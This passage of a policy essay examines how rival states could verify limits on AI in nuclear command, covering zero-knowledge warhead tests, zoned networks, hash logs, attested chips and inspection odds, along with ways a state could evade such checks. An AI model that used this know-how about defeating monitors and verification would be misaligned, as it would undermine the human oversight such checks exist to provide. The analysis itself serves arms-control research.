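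Hackers could find out more by breaking into a rival's nuclear command network and reading its software. But if the rival discovered them, it could not tell whether they had come to read the code or to disable it. Checking compliance this way could therefore raise the risk of accidental war, which the restrictions are meant to prevent.

Data exchanges are cheap and can start quickly. Under New START, the declarations were believable partly because inspectors could visit and count the weapons. But if STRATCOM declared a tool that "ranks 1,000 sites and forwards 250", Chinese officials would have nothing to compare the statement with. They might still learn something from it years later, if a leak or a defector contradicted it.

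Under managed access, the inspector visits the real place but the host hides the sensitive parts, as hosts did with covers under New START. STRATCOM planners could load the ranking tool with invented sites and let a Chinese officer watch it run, then watch a planner review the 750 sites the tool left out. This would show that STRATCOM can work this way, but not that it does so with real targets, because someone could change the settings after the officer left.

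An information barrier hides even more. It is a box that receives the secret measurement from the instrument and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host fears that the box will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green, so both have to examine the design. A common idea is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart.

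For warheads, the box can test for something physical, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. A box for planning software would need an equally exact test for "selecting targets". American lawyers could defend two opposite readings of "selecting" in a single US bill, so American and Chinese engineers would have great trouble turning it into a test the box could apply.

Zero-knowledge tests are the cleverest of the nuclear tools. They prove a claim without revealing anything else. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated a method devised by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, which compares a suspect object with a warhead already known to be real:

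1. The host secretly loads each set of neutron detectors with the reverse of the image that a real warhead would produce.
2. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds its image to the detectors. For a real warhead, the image and its reverse add up to a flat count, so the inspector sees a blank.
3. A fake leaves a visible pattern, unless the host has loaded one set of detectors to suit the fake.
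4. To prevent that, the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes with which object. The trick then fails half the time, and a host who tries it in five separate rounds has a one in 32 chance of escaping.

Researchers are still improving such tests. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a version that places a mask of unknown composition in the beam, so that inspectors measure only the mask and the weapon combined. It also cites related work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, so interest in these tests extends beyond the West.

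These methods need a genuine warhead for comparison, known as a template or "golden copy". *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking one from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, because a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence will have put real warheads on them. But *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) treats proving that the template is genuine as an open problem.

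Inspectors can check in seconds that two software files are identical, but this is useful only if they know that the reference file obeys the rule and that planners actually use it. Unlike a warhead, a program can be in several places at once, so the inspector and the planners' network could have identical copies while a different version is on another machine nearby.

### Separating the planning computer from the missiles

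*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes dividing a military system into zones so that inspectors can check it without seeing all of it. Secret parts go into "quarantine zones", which inspectors never enter and where they assume that AI is present. Parts that perform a regulated act, such as firing a weapon, go into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine. The inspectors trace where the commands to fire come from. If a quarantine zone has no physical connection to a verification zone, AI in the first cannot control the second. If the two are connected, every command between them has to pass through a "checkpoint", a program short enough for an inspector to read.

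Mittelsteadt was writing mainly about drones, but the plan suits part of the nuclear problem fairly well. Planning computers would be in the quarantine zone and launch equipment in the verification zone, so a Chinese inspector could check the link between them without seeing any targets. Mittelsteadt also describes a mixed checkpoint that would accept coordinates from an AI but block an instruction to fire. This would be enough to verify the Senate committee's ban on machine launch decisions, but it would not help verify Gillibrand's ban, because the coordinates are the result of selecting targets.

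Another advantage of limiting physical links is that inspectors mostly look at cables and switches, not code. Seals and cameras like those used at civilian nuclear plants could reveal whether somebody had opened a cabinet after the inspectors left. But a hidden radio receiver could replace a cable, and a planner could print the list of 250 sites and carry it across the room. Even if inspectors could confirm from the separation that a computer cannot fire the missiles, they would still not know whether people chose the targets.

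Some of Mittelsteadt's other ideas work less well here. One is to look for specialised AI chips, on the grounds that a fast-moving drone would be useless without them. But a planning tool can take all night to rank 1,000 sites, so an ordinary processor may be enough. Another is to fit a sensor that records the faint radiation a computer gives off and raises an alarm if the pattern changes. Mittelsteadt cites research in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But militaries shield sensitive computers because this radiation can reveal what the computers are processing, so a government seems unlikely to let a rival attach such a sensor to its launch equipment.

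### What newer proposals add

Most recent work on verification concerns the data centres that train and run the most advanced AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what these data centres are doing: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They conclude that states could eventually become confident in these checks, but that the three technical ones still need a lot of research. Their proposals cover only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. A nuclear planning tool might need one server for one night, so a system designed to detect large training runs would miss it.

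The staff-based methods need no new technology, but they suit nuclear planning less well. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know of a breach and how loyal they are. Few people would know about the ranking tool, all of them would be carefully vetted, and telling China about it would be treason or close to it. A planner could safely report only to a body that both governments had authorised, and neither government is likely to give such a body access to its war plans.

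Some of the technical ideas, such as a tamper-evident log, could still help on a small scale. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. If STRATCOM sent China the latest hash every day, STRATCOM could not rewrite last month's log without China noticing, and the hashes would reveal nothing about the contents. This would largely remove the worry that the office keeping the log might edit it, but the log would still miss work that nobody entered.

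A cryptographic commitment can fix a software version without revealing it. STRATCOM would combine the program with a long random number, hash the result and give the hash to China. Years later, perhaps after retiring the program, it could hand over the program and the number, and Chinese engineers could check that they produced the same hash. Until then, the random number would stop China from testing guesses against the hash. This matters most for short statements, because anyone could work out the hashes of "yes" and "no". The method proves that the program existed in that form when China received the hash, but not that planners used it.

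Cryptography can also prove limited facts about secret data. In principle, STRATCOM could prove that every site on its committed target list has a digital signature from an authorised officer, without revealing the sites or the officers. But officers can sign without reading, so the proof would not show that they had reviewed the sites. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines claims that nobody can check without an outside judgement or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. It cites earlier work showing that quick checks of computations of this kind face limits, with or without secrecy. Whether an officer weighed the evidence about a site also depends on somebody's judgement.

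Attested hardware can report which program a chip is running. The chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs it with a secret key that its maker installed. A rival could then receive a signed statement that the chip was running the approved version. But both countries would have to trust the maker. China would doubt a signature from an American chip, and the Pentagon would not put a Chinese chip into nuclear command.

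A flexHEG is a proposed secure processor that would check or enforce rules on AI chips. Two papers consider putting it into military systems, though both call such uses speculative. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that if the device only verifies compliance, a state could stop it at any moment and then break its commitments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that the owner might swap out the chip in a conflict. Companies are developing related tools to reassure their customers, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would be surprised if these tools protected secrets to the standard states demand in arms control.

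Observing each other's exercises would require much less invention. Chinese officers could watch an American crew receive a practice launch order, authenticate it and turn their keys together, and American officers could watch the Chinese equivalent. This would be decent evidence that the equipment needs human action, at least at that site. It would reveal little about how the president's options were written, or how launches would work in a war if the crew had orders to use a faster procedure.

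### Five visits to twenty sites

Suppose each country declares 20 planning and command sites, two of which are breaking the rules, and its rival may inspect five a year, chosen at random. The chance that the inspectors miss both in a given year is 15/20 × 14/19, or 55%, so the chance that they visit at least one offending site is about 45%. To raise that chance to at least 90%, they would have to visit 14 of the 20.

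A visit may not reveal the breach, however. With missiles it usually would, because an extra warhead is visible as an extra shape even under a cover. If inspectors who visit an offending computer room recognise the forbidden software 30% of the time, their chance of discovering a breach that year is only 14.5%. In the invented example from Coe and Vaynman's model, deterring the slower cheat required a 37.5% chance of detection. The same visits would meet that threshold if they always revealed a breach, but not at a 30% recognition rate. A country comparing inspection schemes would therefore have to consider how likely a visit is to reveal a breach, as well as the number of visits. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, make a similar point about arms control generally, that verification tools are not all equal.

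Repeating the visits helps if the breach stays where it is. Over four years, the chance of visiting an offending site rises to 91% and the chance of recognising a breach to 47%. But software can move between visits. A day's notice of which site the inspectors will enter gives the hosts ample time to delete a program and restore it afterwards.

Inspectors who visit only declared sites have no chance of detecting a violation at an undeclared one, even if they visit all 20 declared sites every week. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, notes that early international safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although outsiders discovered the weapons programmes, or governments abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.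 A ranking tool is easier to hide than an enrichment plant because it needs only an office, not a large building and a supply of uranium.

### Which restrictions a rival could check

These limits affect some restrictions much more than others. In the table, "partly now" means that the methods exist, not that any government has agreed to them.

| Restriction | Evidence a rival could seek | Prospect | Main gap |
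|---|---|---|---|
| No planning computer can send a launch order | Cables, switches and seals at declared sites, and an observed drill | Partly now | Hidden links and undeclared sites |
| No AI authenticates launch messages | A short checkpoint program, its hash and an attested chip | With research | Another version for wartime |
| No AI selects targets | Signed reviews, logs and proofs about the target list | Hardly at all | Whether people chose what they signed |
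| No AI advises the leader | Leaks and defectors | Hardly at all | Any private computer |

The entry for message authentication is the most uncertain. The program that checks a code can be small and change rarely, so it suits hashing and attestation. But it is among the most closely guarded software a country has, and a rival who learned enough to find a flaw might be able to block a genuine order or forge one. Research might produce a way to prove that the program contains no machine learning without revealing anything else about it, but a government would have to trust that proof with its whole deterrent.

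Lin thinks even this table is too hopeful. Lin argues that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is actually running, and a determined cheat could easily disguise that code's purpose. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre are more optimistic. They consider a total ban on military AI unworkable but think states could prohibit some uses if they clearly defined those uses and could check each other's compliance.

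Lin's argument is convincing for target selection and advice, which leave no physical trace. It is weaker for a launch link, because an inspector can see that there is no cable without reading any code. A cheat could add a hidden link later, as Lin would probably reply, but how much this matters depends on the standard for verification. Mittelsteadt quotes a test from Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, that does not require catching every violation. Verification is effective under this test if it detects a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the cheat any benefit.

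By Nitze's test, a secret tool for ranking targets may not matter much, because it would save the rival's planners some time but probably leave the other side's forces as able to deter an attack as before. A computer that could launch missiles by itself would matter a great deal, even at one site. So the restriction that a rival could check best is also the one whose breach would be most dangerous. Rival states could reasonably negotiate inspections of launch links and leave target selection to domestic law, where American overseers can see at least some of the evidence.

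### What confidence-building measures could add

Governments that refuse inspections can still take voluntary steps to reduce suspicion. RAND studied non-nuclear command systems for the British government and found that shared research, joint experiments and crisis channels were more feasible than binding treaties or independent oversight. This probably applies even more to nuclear command, which is more secret. Fujimoto and Benz likewise suspect it is too early for arms control on military AI, because countries are still working out how they want to use it. They recommend starting with confidence-building measures.

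Agreeing on definitions would be a useful start. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports that countries have no shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control", which holds back common standards. Officials could discuss a glossary without revealing secrets. They could work through cases, such as the software that ranks 1,000 sites, and find out whether the other side would call that "selection".

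The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project, which includes the Arms Control Association and a research group at Berkeley, is drawing up a list of policies to prevent the worst harms of using AI in nuclear operations. It plans to test the policies in tabletop exercises for the United States, then ask experts on other nuclear powers whether they would work in those countries. Consulting these experts is important because a measure that relies on an active legislature or a free press would have little effect in China or Russia.

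Countries could also prepare to explain an accident. Fujimoto and Benz warn that if an AI failure looks like an attack, a government that cannot explain it convincingly will struggle to calm its rival. If faulty software raised the alert level of some missile units, for example, the government could open that day's log and use the daily hash to prove that it had not altered the record afterwards. This would take hours or days, which is too slow for a decision about incoming missiles but soon enough to stop a crisis from getting worse. Because the government might have to reveal how its warning system failed, it should decide beforehand which parts of the log it is willing to show.

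Scientists can also begin testing inspection methods long before a treaty exists. An international group of seismologists spent two decades developing ideas that later became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley cites this as a model but thinks work on AI would have to move much faster. From 2007, Britain and Norway rehearsed warhead inspections together, using a mock weapon so nobody had to reveal a real design.

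American and Chinese engineers could do something similar in a mock planning centre with invented targets. One team would hide a forbidden program there, and the other would try to find it under agreed limits on access. After enough rounds, both governments would have a measured figure to replace the 30% invented above, and could judge whether inspections were worth the secrets they would reveal.
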